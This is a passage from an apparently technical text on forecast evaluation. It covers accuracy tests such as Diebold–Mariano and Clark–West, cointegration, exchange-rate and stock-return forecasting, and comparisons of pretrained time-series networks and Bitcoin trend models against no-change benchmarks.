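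A VAR forecasts several series, so the forecaster may want one number for the whole system. The simplest is an average of the error ratios, and it should be a geometric average. Suppose the candidate's MSE is 0.5 times the benchmark's for one series and 2 times the benchmark's for another. The ordinary average of these ratios is 1.25, so the candidate appears worse. If we divide the benchmark's MSE by the candidate's instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and the average is still 1.25, so the benchmark now appears worse, whereas the geometric average is 1 in both cases.

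A geometric average can still fall below 1 when the candidate loses to the benchmark on most series. For example, a candidate with a ratio of 0.10 on one series and 1.10 on nine others has a geometric average of 0.87. A report should always give the individual ratios alongside the average.

Other summaries start from a matrix with the MSE of each series on the diagonal and the average product of each pair of errors elsewhere. When the forecasts are unbiased, this is the covariance matrix of the errors. The matrix's **trace** is the sum of the MSEs. It depends on the units, since measuring an interest rate in hundredths of a percentage point instead of percentage points multiplies its MSE by 10,000, so that series can dominate the sum. The trace also ignores how errors in different series are related.

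The **determinant** avoids both problems. For two series it is

MSE₁ × MSE₂ − (average of e₁ × e₂)²

Changing the units multiplies the candidate's and the benchmark's determinants by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose every MSE is 1, the candidate's two errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the benchmark's errors are uncorrelated. The ratio of traces is 1, but the ratio of determinants is 0.36. The candidate predicts the difference between the series much better, with an MSE of 0.4 compared with 2, but predicts their sum worse, with an MSE of 3.6 compared with 2. The candidate is clearly better overall by the determinant, but it is a worse choice for someone who needs to forecast the sum.

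### Scoring joint forecast distributions

Unlike the trace and the determinant, the log score and the energy score use the probabilities that the forecaster stated. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, describe them as the most popular scores for joint forecasts. Lower is better for both, and the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or understating the uncertainty.

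The log score is

LS = −log f(y)

where y is the list of outcomes for all the series and f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to them. A forecaster needs a formula for the density, which many modern models don't provide because they produce random draws instead. A single outcome that the forecast treated as nearly impossible can also dominate the average.

The energy score needs only draws:

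ES = average distance from X to y − ½ × average distance from X to X*

Here X and X* are independent draws from the forecast, and the distance is the straight-line distance between two points. A forecast far from the outcome raises the first term. The second term rewards spread, so that a forecaster who honestly reports wide uncertainty doesn't lose to an overconfident one. Because the distance combines all the series, the forecaster should first put them on a common scale.

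The log score and the energy score can differ greatly in how heavily they penalize the same mistake. Suppose the errors of two series each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and a benchmark gets everything right except that it assumes independence. Its average log score is 0.51 worse than the correct forecast's, which means that the correct forecast gives the outcomes a density 1.7 times as high on geometric average. Its energy score is 0.868, only 3% worse than the correct forecast's 0.843. If a model is meant to predict how errors move together, a small gain in the energy score may therefore correspond to a large improvement in the correlations.

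### Why long-run links seem worthless at long horizons

The choice of score matters most for cointegrated series, which share a long-run link. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them, such as the gap between them, keeps returning to a stable average. Consumption and income are a common example. Many economists expected modelling this link to improve forecasts most at long horizons, since it concerns the long run.

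Christoffersen and Diebold (1998), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, showed that by standard measures, accounting for cointegration improves forecasts at short horizons but not at long ones. If consumption is unusually high relative to income today, a model can predict that the gap will close, which helps over the next few quarters. At horizons long enough for the gap to have closed, its size today doesn't help forecast either series.

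Their example has two series:

x(t) = x(t−1) + ε(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The series x is a random walk, and y equals x plus temporary noise. This is the local-level model from the section on exponential smoothing, except that the candidate also uses the level, x, as a separate series. A univariate forecast of y requires estimating the level from past values of y, and exponential smoothing is the best way to do that. The best univariate forecast of x is no change, and the candidate can't improve on it.

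With the variance of v as the unit and q as the variance of ε, the MSEs at horizon h are

candidate: hq for x, and hq + 1 for y

univariate forecasts: hq for x, and hq + 1 + α for y

where α is the best smoothing parameter. The candidate's advantage is α at every horizon. It never disappears, but the unavoidable error hq keeps growing and makes it look small. Forecasts of the gap y − x are different, because the gap doesn't wander. The candidate's MSE for the gap is 1 and the univariate forecasts' is 1 + α, whatever the horizon.

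| Periods ahead | Sum of the two MSEs | Gap between the series | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

*Candidate's error measure divided by that of the univariate forecasts, with q = 1 and known coefficients.*

The last column shows the measure that Christoffersen and Diebold recommend. It adds the squared error for the gap to the squared error for the latest one-period change in x, so it accounts for both the link between the series and the accuracy of the forecasts. The candidate is 24% better by this measure at every horizon.

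Simulations by Robert Engle and Byung Sam Yoo in 1987 seemed to show that cointegration improves long-horizon forecasts even by standard measures. Christoffersen and Diebold trace this result to the benchmark, an unrestricted VAR in levels. Estimates of such a VAR tend to understate how persistent the series are, so its forecasts drift back towards an average to which the series need not return. The cointegrated model forecast better because it treated the series as having no fixed average, as a random walk also does. When Christoffersen and Diebold repeated the experiment with 100 observations, a VAR in changes that left out the cointegrating relationship did just as well as the cointegrated model at long horizons by the standard measure.

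Evidence from real data is less clear. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) compares methods that model long-run links with methods that ignore them, using US macroeconomic series at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. The results varied by series and horizon and gave no conclusive sign that the links mattered. The theory assumes that the forecaster knows the link, as when it is the difference between two interest rates. A forecaster who has to estimate the link loses some of the gain.

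If anyone will use the gap between two series, as a refiner would use the spread between two grades of oil, the forecaster should add that gap as a target. The gap needs its own benchmark, because a pair of no-change forecasts implies that the gap will stay at today's value. Smoothing the gap directly, or forecasting its historical average, would be harder to beat.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

A ratio of 0.95 may be luck. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, the forecaster calculates the loss difference

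d(t) = benchmark's squared error − candidate's squared error

A positive average favours the candidate. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error:

DM = average of d / √(V/P)

where P is the number of forecasts and V measures how much d varies. If the forecasts are equally accurate, DM is roughly a standard normal variable in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

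At horizons above one, V has to allow for overlap. A twelve-month forecast made in January and another made in February cover eleven of the same months, so a shock in June affects both errors. If each method's forecasts are the best possible with its information, errors h periods apart don't overlap, and the standard formula is

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)

Here γ₀ is the variance of d and γⱼ is the covariance of d with its value j periods earlier. Because twelve-month errors from successive months overlap, the average of 120 squared errors for a random walk is about as uncertain as the average of 15 independent ones.

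In small samples the original test rejects equal accuracy too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997:

corrected DM = DM × √{[P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P] / P}

They also replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts, the correction lowers the statistic by 1% at a horizon of one period and by 29% at twelve. A DM statistic of 2.5 at twelve periods becomes 1.78, below the critical value of 2.02.

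Even with the correction, the test can fail in very small samples. V is a sum of estimated covariances, some of which may be negative, so V can be negative too, and the test statistic then can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that at a horizon of six this happened in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative V as zero, which means declaring the difference significant. Harvey and colleagues instead recommend an estimate of V that is never negative, with critical values suited to small samples. They cite four published studies that used the standard test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more.

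Simple benchmarks can also cause a problem because the test assumes that loss differences far apart in time are nearly unrelated. A benchmark that adapts slowly may be wrong in the same direction for years, so the candidate is more accurate for a long stretch and then less accurate for another. Coroneo and Iacone (2021), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated series of 50 loss differences with a correlation of 0.9 between successive values. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, a test at the 5% level rejected equality in 9% to 57% of simulations, depending on how many frequencies they used to estimate V. Autocorrelation also made the test worse at finding real differences. With one typical setting, it detected a particular difference every time without autocorrelation, but only 38% of the time when the correlation was 0.9.

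Coroneo and Iacone illustrate this with euro-area inflation. At short horizons, an autoregression was more accurate than a constant forecast of 2% or a moving average, but the difference was not significant in the test. Exponential smoothing with a very low smoothing parameter would carry the same risk, while the one-step no-change forecast usually carries less because it moves straight to the latest observed value. Plotting the loss differences over time is a useful check, because their average is a poor summary if they stay positive for several years and then turn negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) developed a version of the test for cases where relative accuracy changes over time.

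### The Clark–West test

As the first section explained, a larger model that has nothing to add should have a higher MSE than a benchmark nested in it. Clark and West simulated this situation in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (2004), with 120 months of data for estimation and 144 forecasts. The larger model's MSE exceeded the no-change forecast's in 90% of simulations. The Diebold–Mariano test therefore rarely detects useful information in the larger model.

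The Clark–West test removes the expected penalty. For each forecast, one calculates

f(t) = e_b² − [e_c² − (ŷ_b − ŷ_c)²]

where e_b and e_c are the benchmark's and the candidate's errors and ŷ_b and ŷ_c are their forecasts. The term in round brackets, squared, estimates the noise that the extra coefficients add. If the benchmark is a no-change forecast, this term is simply the square of the change that the candidate predicts. The test statistic is the average of f divided by its standard error, with an allowance for overlap at horizons above one. The test is one-sided, and a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

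The Clark–West statistic is only approximately normal, but the approximation works well for one-step-ahead forecasts. In 48 sets of simulations in *Approximately Normal Tests*, the extra variables had no predictive value, so a correct test at the 10% level should have rejected the null hypothesis 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was 8% for the Clark–West test and 0.8% for the unadjusted comparison. For longer horizons and small samples, bootstrapped critical values worked better.

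The algebra from the first section shows why the test can reject when the candidate is less accurate. With e as the benchmark's error and d as the candidate's forecast minus the benchmark's,

f = e² − (e − d)² + d² = 2 × e × d

A significant result therefore requires only that the average of e × d be clearly positive, while a lower MSE requires that average to exceed half the average of d². If it falls between these two thresholds, the candidate departs from the benchmark in the right direction but too far to lower the MSE.

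The GDP example with a rolling window falls in this range. The candidate's MSE of 3.93 was slightly higher than the benchmark's 3.89, but the average of d² was about 1, so the adjusted MSE was about 2.9. The Clark–West statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5% level. These figures imply that a simple average of the two forecasts would have had an MSE of about 3.65, 6% less than the benchmark's. A forecaster who finds a significant Clark–West statistic and a ratio above 1 should therefore consider combining the forecasts, or shrinking the candidate towards the benchmark, before discarding the candidate.

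The Clark–West test suits questions about how accurate forecasts would be with the true coefficients. For someone choosing a forecast to publish, the Diebold–Mariano test with a rolling window is better. It fits the approach Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed in 2006, which compares forecasting methods as people use them, including estimation error. This is one of two approaches that Clark and McCracken distinguish in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (2010).

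Exponential smoothing usually isn't a special case of a VAR with a few lags, so the Diebold–Mariano test is the natural choice for comparing their forecasts.

### An example in which the tests disagree

Gogas uses simulated data to show such results side by side. The task is to forecast next month's unemployment rate from industrial production, prices, money, the policy interest rate and stock returns. The program tuned ten versions of its learning algorithms on the first 229 months and selected gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It then forecast the last 58 months.

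| Measure | Gradient boosting | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, data used for fitting | 0.076 | 0.177 |
| RMSE, test months | 0.224 | 0.183 |
| R², test months | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Diebold–Mariano test | p = 0.054 | |
| Clark–West test | p = 0.032 | |

The candidate's RMSE was 57% lower than the random walk's on the data used for fitting, but 22% higher in the test months, which is a 50% higher MSE. Unemployment moves slowly, so a forecast with an R² of 0.87 can still do worse than the no-change forecast, as this one did.

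The Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.054 means that a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. Here the difference favours the random walk, so it does not support the candidate. The Clark–West p-value of 0.032 indicates that the candidate's departures from the no-change forecast tended to be in the right direction, but they were too large given how weakly they predicted the actual changes. By the algebra above, their typical size must have been at least 0.13 percentage points, compared with a typical monthly change in unemployment of 0.18.

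The Clark–West result needs some caution because the listed predictors don't include the latest unemployment rate, so the random walk isn't a special case of the candidate model, and because the theory behind the test covers linear regressions, not decision trees. It is safer to read the result as a sign that combining the two forecasts might help. Leaving out the latest rate also put the candidate at a disadvantage. A model that predicted the change in unemployment from the same variables would have started from the random walk and might have done better. On these results, the no-change forecast was the better one to publish.

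### Testing many models and horizons

A forecaster who tests twelve horizons at the 5% level has up to a 46% chance of at least one false success if the tests are independent. The real chance is lower because forecasts at neighbouring horizons tend to succeed or fail together, but still well above 5%. Testing several candidates raises it further.

Holm's correction is a simple remedy for multiple testing. With ten tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9 and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. The unemployment example compared gradient boosting with the random walk and nine other models, making ten tests. The correction raised the p-value for the random-walk comparison from 0.054 to 0.378.

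The **model confidence set**, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, compares models without choosing one as the reference. It starts with all the models, including the benchmarks, and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the worst model and tests again. It stops when the test no longer rejects, and the remaining set should contain the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A large set means that the data can't separate the models. In *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, the 90% sets for three measures of real activity excluded almost none of the methods one month ahead. If the no-change forecast stays in the set, there is little reason to prefer a more complicated model.

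Rogier Quaedvlieg proposed tests in 2021 that treat all the horizons together. One requires the candidate to be more accurate at every horizon, which is too strict for many VARs because they may beat the random walk for two quarters and then only match it. Another compares a weighted average of the losses, so that a gain at one horizon can make up for a loss at another. The choice of weights matters because errors at long horizons are larger and would dominate an equally weighted average. Separate ratios for each horizon are still necessary, since a joint test doesn't show at which horizons a gain occurred.

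### How evaluation choices changed the winner

Islam and Mohammed's marketplace study shows how much the design can matter. They work for the company that runs the marketplace, and they tested its forecast against other methods, including pretrained neural networks. The company's forecast is last year's value for the same month, adjusted for recent growth. Each forecast covered six months.

| | Total for the whole market | Individual customers |
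|---|---|---|
| Rank of the company's forecast | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly more accurate | 0 | 19 |
| Errors in each Diebold–Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two columns used somewhat different methods and forecast origins, but the company's forecast still fell from second to 17th when both used the same 19 methods and origins. Customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can forecast the smooth total, but to forecast a single customer, a method has to average out a lot of noise, and the company's method doesn't. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into groups by size, the company's forecast did worse as the groups became smaller.

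Even tiny differences can be statistically significant when a test uses tens of thousands of forecast errors. Those errors also aren't independent, since one event can affect many customers in the same month. To check whether this affected their result, Islam and Mohammed averaged the loss differences within each month, which left only 25 observations. All 19 methods remained significantly better, so the result didn't depend on treating customers as independent.

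The size of the gains depended on the benchmark. For individual customers, the pretrained network TimesFM 2.5 had an average scaled error 24% lower than the company's forecast, but it beat an exponentially weighted average of recent months by only 2%. That average ranked seventh, ahead of several neural networks. Simple smoothing therefore achieved most of the network's improvement over the company's forecast.

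Scoring forecast intervals instead of single numbers changed the ranking again. Across the 25 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and interval quality was 0.39, and for customers with infrequent orders it was 0.02. Changing the horizon from six months to twelve had much less effect, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

A ranking from one company's data may not apply elsewhere, so Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on public data with fewer methods. On the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition, a forecast like the company's ranked first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism data, where even the small series are fairly smooth, it again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better. The interval ranking changed much less on the Walmart data than on the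 marketplace data, with a correlation of 0.89, so the larger changes may be specific to the marketplace.

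## How hard the benchmarks are to beat for exchange rates and asset prices

Traders act on any price movement they can predict, so exchange rates and share prices should be among the hardest series on which to beat the no-change forecast. Forty years of tests mostly support this. At horizons of up to a few months, models are usually either less accurate than the no-change forecast or only very slightly more accurate. The largest reported gains are for exchange rates several years ahead, for which even three decades of data contain only a handful of independent periods.

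### Meese and Rogoff's test

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange-rate theories of the 1970s on the dollar's value against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted average of currencies. Their three structural models explained the exchange rate by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. The first assumed that goods prices adjust at once, the second assumed that they adjust slowly, and the third added trade balances. Meese and Rogoff also tried a VAR that contained the exchange rate and the explanatory variables.

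They re-estimated each model every month and forecast 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. None of the models was more accurate overall than the no-change forecast. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, rank this among the most replicated negative results in macroeconomics.

Meese and Rogoff had even given the structural models an advantage. A model that explains the exchange rate by money supplies and interest rates needs forecasts of those variables to forecast the exchange rate. Meese and Rogoff used the values that later occurred, so poor forecasts of the explanatory variables could not explain the models' failure. Either the equations were wrong, the coefficients changed, or there were too few data to estimate them. Exchange rates had floated only since 1973, and the first forecasts used less than four years of monthly data.

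A model that wins with this advantage has explained exchange rates after the fact. Nobody could have made its forecasts at the time.

### Which predictors helped, and against which random walk

Barbara Rossi reviewed the later attempts in 2013 and repeated many of them on longer data. She concluded that predictability depends on the predictor, horizon, sample period, model and method of evaluation. It was most apparent in linear models with few coefficients, and for two kinds of predictor: the variables central banks respond to when they set interest rates, mainly inflation and output, and a country's net foreign assets (what it owns abroad minus what it owes).

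Even so, most of the error ratios in Rossi's own tests were above 1, both one month or quarter ahead and four years ahead, according to *Exchange rates and fundamentals: Forecasting with long maturity forward rates* (Darvas and Schepp, 2024). Of 111 MSE ratios at four years, only two were below 1, each by 1%. The two findings are compatible because a predictor can pass the Clark–West test with a ratio above 1.

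Rossi found the random walk without drift to be the toughest benchmark. The earlier condition for including drift explains why. If an exchange rate's monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, their average over 20 years has a standard error of 3%/√240, or 0.19% a month. Estimating the drift would therefore improve the forecast only if the true drift exceeded 2.3% a year. Few exchange rates between major currencies sustain a drift that large for decades, so estimating it usually just adds noise.

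### Forecasts from long-maturity forward rates

Darvas and Schepp make the strongest recent claim to have beaten this benchmark. They use forward exchange rates, which fix a price today for exchanging currencies at a later date, and calculate them from today's exchange rate and the two countries' interest rates. For example, if a dollar costs 1.80 marks and ten-year interest rates are 2% in Germany and 4% in the United States, the ten-year forward price of a dollar is 1.80 × (1.02/1.04)¹⁰, or about 1.48 marks.

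The forward rate does badly when used in the obvious way, as a forecast of the future exchange rate. For the dollar against the mark, which the euro replaced in 1999, its MSE is 1.01 times that of the no-change forecast at one month and 1.21 times at three years.

Darvas and Schepp use it in another way. They start from the same present-value model as Engel and West and show that a long-maturity forward rate approximates the gap between the exchange rate and its equilibrium value. With s for the logarithm of the exchange rate and d for that of the forward rate, their model is

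s(t+1) − s(t) = θ₁ + θ₂ d(t) + error

d(t+1) = θ₃ + θ₄ d(t) + error

The coefficient θ₂ is negative, so a currency whose long forward price is unusually high tends to fall. For the ten-year mark–dollar rate, the 95% confidence interval for θ₂ is −0.059 to −0.018. If the forward rate is 10% above its normal level, the model predicts a fall of 0.2% to 0.6% over the next month. This fall is small compared with ordinary monthly movements, but the predicted falls accumulate at longer horizons.

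Darvas and Schepp estimated the model on month-end data from 1979 and forecast from 1990 to January 2023. They averaged the forecasts from three-, five- and ten-year forward rates. The last column of the table shows an unrestricted VAR in levels that also uses the forward rate.

| Months ahead | Mark (euro) per dollar | Pound per dollar | Pound per mark (euro) | VAR, mark (euro) per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
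| 1 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.029 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 1.096 |
| 12 | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.965 | 1.047 |
| 36 | 0.697 | 0.784 | 0.936 | 0.738 |
| 60 | 0.576 | 0.737 | 0.968 | 0.623 |

*MSE ratio to the no-change forecast.*

The gain at one month is less than 1% for all three pairs, but at five years it is 42% for the mark and 26% for the pound against the dollar. The VAR uses similar information with fewer restrictions, and it is less accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons of up to a year. At twelve months its MSE is 4.7% higher than the benchmark's, but it passes the Clark–West test with a p-value of 0.008, which indicates that the forward rate contains information about the exchange rate.

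### How much of the gain would last

Several results in the same study weaken the claim. From 2007 to 2010, the three-year mark–dollar forecasts had 3.1 times the MSE of the no-change forecast and got the direction right only 19% of the time. Darvas and Schepp attribute this to the rush into safe assets during the financial crisis and to central banks' large bond purchases. The explanation is reasonable, but a forecaster in 2007 could not have known that the model would fail.

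The gains also depend on estimating the models over a long period. When Darvas and Schepp estimated the mark–dollar model on moving windows of 15 years or less, it was less accurate than the no-change forecast at one, three and six months. For the pound against the dollar, starting the estimation in 1985 instead of 1979 raised the five-year ratio from 0.74 to 0.99, so most of that gain depends on including the dollar's sharp rise in the early 1980s.

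Forward rates may not explain all of the full model's accuracy. An autoregression on the past exchange rate alone has a five-year ratio of 0.76 for the pound against the dollar, almost as low as the full model's. For the pound against the mark, the real exchange rate (adjusted for consumer prices) predicts much better, with a five-year ratio of 0.69. In both cases, the exchange rate returned towards some normal level over several years. In 2008, Engel and colleagues recommended pooling currencies and using long horizons. Pooling lowers the five-year ratio for the pound against the mark to 0.78 but slightly raises it for the two dollar rates.

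Darvas and Schepp's choice of currencies is also a concern. They report that the model forecasts well for twelve pairs but present results for only three, partly because statistical tests show that these pairs' long forward rates return to a stable average. The model works only if forward rates behave this way, but the tests use data up to 2023, and a forecaster in 1990 didn't know which rates would. The three pairs also aren't independent, since any two of the exchange rates determine the third.

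Finally, 33 years contain fewer than seven separate five-year periods, and the forecasts overlap so much that a few large swings in the dollar can produce most of the apparent gain. In a simulation with three-year investments, the model made the same choice as a carry trade (borrowing in a currency with low interest rates to invest in one with high rates) in nine of eleven cases and earned about the same in total. There is fairly good evidence that these exchange rates return slowly to a normal level, but future gains will probably be smaller than 42%.

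### Explaining the dollar since 1999

Engel and Wu (2024) revisit Meese and Rogoff's question for the dollar in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*. Their model explains monthly changes in the exchange rate using real interest rates, expected inflation, the American trade balance, and measures of global risk and of demand for safe, easily traded assets. From January 1999 to August 2023, it explains 25% to 30% of the variance of the dollar's monthly changes against the euro, the pound, the Swedish krona, the Norwegian krone and the New Zealand dollar, and about 40% against the Canadian and Australian dollars.

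The same model fitted poorly when Engel and Wu estimated it on 20-year samples starting in the 1970s, and the fit improved almost steadily as the samples moved forward. They attribute the improvement to inflation targeting. When central banks did not respond strongly enough to inflation, exchange rates could move on self-fulfilling expectations that no economic variable would capture. Estimates of how each central bank set interest rates show that its response to inflation became stronger at about the dates this explanation requires. This evidence is only suggestive, because many other things changed over the same decades.

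Engel and Wu also ran a test in the style of Meese and Rogoff, re-estimating the model every month on the latest 20 years. The Clark–West test found no predictive value in the early years but strongly favoured the model over the random walk in the later ones.

The result reverses Meese and Rogoff's, but it concerns explanation rather than forecasting. The model relates each month's exchange-rate change to the same month's interest rates and risk measures. If a forecaster knew those a month ahead, an R² of 0.25 would correspond to an MSE ratio of about 0.75. Without that knowledge, the best one-month ratio in the table above is 0.991. Risk measures such as expected share-price volatility are market outcomes, and are no easier to predict than the dollar. Engel and Wu treat the yen and the Swiss franc separately, partly because investors also buy those currencies in a crisis, so the model does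 not explain exchange rates in general.

### Why the benchmark for shares is the average return

Investors expect a reward for holding risky shares, so share prices tend to rise. The usual benchmark is therefore the historical mean, which is the average of all returns up to the forecast origin, often measured in excess of the Treasury bill rate. For the logarithm of the price, this is a random walk with drift.

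Drift matters more at longer horizons. Suppose returns average 8% a year with a standard deviation of 16%. Over a year, a forecast of zero has an MSE 25% higher than a forecast equal to the true average, since (8/16)² is 0.25. Over a month the difference is about 2%, and over a day 0.1%. A zero-return forecast is therefore a fair benchmark for daily returns, but almost any model with a constant would beat it for annual returns.

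In 2008, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch compared the historical mean with the predictors that economists had proposed for the American stock market, including dividend yields, earnings relative to prices, interest rates and inflation. Most of the predictors had performed poorly for 30 years, even within the data used for fitting, and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

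*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) cites this as one side of a continuing debate. On the other side, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson reported in 2008 that some predictors beat the historical mean slightly if the forecaster rules out results that contradict theory, such as a negative expected reward for risk. Reducing MSE by half a percent can benefit an investor, though so small an improvement is very hard to distinguish from luck.

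Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later repeated the exercise with 29 variables that economists had proposed since the first study. More than a third were no longer significant even in the data used for fitting, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well, though one would expect a few of the 29 to do so by chance.

### How a weak benchmark flatters a forecast of returns

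Several studies in 2026 tested whether neural networks pretrained on large collections of other series could do better. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta shares over the next 20 business days, from ten forecast origins between August 2024 and February 2026. They compared the networks with a forecast of zero return every day and with a seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the return from five business days earlier.

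For each share, the next table shows the model with the lowest error relative to the seasonal benchmark. TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 are pretrained, while iTransformer is trained only on that share.

| Share and model | Ratio to seasonal no-change | Ratio to zero return |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, TimesFM 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Amazon, Moirai 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Google, Moirai 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| JPMorgan, TimesFM 2.5 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
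| Meta, iTransformer | 0.81 | 1.05 |

*Ratios of mean absolute errors.*

For Apple, the model's error is 37% lower than the seasonal benchmark's but 3% higher than the zero forecast's. As with the last-return forecast in the artificial markets, the seasonal forecast's typical error is √2 times that of the zero forecast if returns are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility. Forecasting zero, which requires no model, would then have a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, in the first column. A ratio of 0.63 or 0.77 in that column is therefore not evidence of skill.

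The gains for Amazon and Google look more impressive because they hold against the zero forecast, but the Google figure is implausibly large. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves note that models of daily returns usually explain less than 1% of the variance. Two of the tests they tabulate showed a significant improvement on the zero forecast, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.042, but neither would remain significant after a correction for multiple testing.

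The study's rankings are also less reliable than its comparisons with the zero forecast, because at least two models were apparently scored on different days. For Apple's logarithmic returns, the published figures imply that the zero forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.0101 in the comparison with TimesFM and 0.0121 in the comparison with Chronos, another pretrained network. The zero forecast is the same for every model, so these errors should be equal if the days were the same. TimesFM ranks first for Apple because its raw error is lowest, but it did worse than the zero forecast, which Chronos beat by 0.5%.

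Pretraining on general data may also be poorly suited to this task. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin cite a 2025 study by Eghbal Rahimikia and colleagues in which networks pretrained this way did worse than standard methods on daily share returns from around the world. Pretraining on financial data closed much of the gap.

### Index futures over minutes and hours

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 index futures. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan in advance and opened the main test data, from January 2025 to spring 2026, only once. Five pretrained networks forecast 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead from four versions of the input, such as prices or returns, giving 160 combinations of network, input, horizon and market.

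None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast, and the best had a mean absolute error 0.7% higher than that forecast's. None of 120 combinations beat it on a later sample either, from September and October 2026, after every network had been released. Much of the error came from predicting moves that were too large. The networks predicted moves of about the same size when Upadhyay randomized the directions of the real one-minute returns.

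Other measures made the same forecasts look good. The correlation between forecast and actual prices was above 0.9996 for every network, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast. Another measure ranks the forecasts made within one day and compares their order with that of the outcomes. One network scored 0.19 on it at 30 minutes, although its error was 72% higher than the benchmark's. A rule that always predicts a return to the recent average price scored 0.35. That rule still averaged 0.33 when the directions of the price changes were random, so almost all of its score came from the measure itself. Within a single day, high prices tend to come before falls even on a random walk, because the day's highest price can only be followed by lower ones.

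The test could miss a small effect. Upadhyay created artificial series in which the direction of each one-minute move repeated more often than chance. When the direction repeated 55% of the time, even forecasts that used the true process showed no significant gain. At 80%, the networks recovered a third to a half of the possible gain at five minutes, but the two networks tested at 30 minutes did worse than the no-change forecast. The study cannot rule out a profit large enough to cover trading costs, but it does show that these networks, used as supplied, are no better than the simplest forecast on this kind of data.

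### The S&P 500 one day ahead

Sitaula and Opitz forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 from nine variables, including the current level, expected volatility, the value of the dollar, the policy interest rate, unemployment and consumer sentiment. They trained on data starting in 2006 and tested on 966 days from September 2021 to July 2025. They ran each neural network 30 times because its results depend on random starting values.

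| Forecast | RMSE, index points |
|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 |
| Best recurrent neural network, average of 30 runs | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory), average of 30 runs | 54.06 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 |

The best network had an RMSE ratio of 1.015, or an MSE ratio of 1.03. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks lowered the RMSE to 53.71, which was not significantly different from the benchmark's (p = 0.25). Adding drift to the benchmark would hardly matter, because the index rose by only about two points a day over the test period.

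Many published studies report much lower errors for similar networks. Sitaula and Opitz trace the difference to three practices. Some researchers smooth the actual prices before scoring the forecasts, which removes part of the movement that the model failed to predict. Some leave out the no-change forecast. Others report only the best of many training runs. In its best run, one of the weaker types of network in their study had an error of 52.99, just below the benchmark's, although every version had a higher average error than the benchmark. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that the three practices together can make an RMSE of about 55 look like 34.

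### Bitcoin up to two years ahead

Baquero and Menezes tested whether a trend beats the no-change forecast for Bitcoin, whose price has risen enormously since 2010. They made forecasts from 1 January of each year from 2014 to 2024. The main trend they tested is a power law, in which the price is proportional to Bitcoin's age raised to a fixed power. With their full-sample estimate of 5.64 for that power, the price rises about 50-fold each time Bitcoin's age doubles, so percentage growth slows as Bitcoin gets older.

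| Months ahead | Power law | Random walk with drift | Exponential smoothing with trend | p-value, power law against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.98 | 0.717 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 2.04 | 0.196 |
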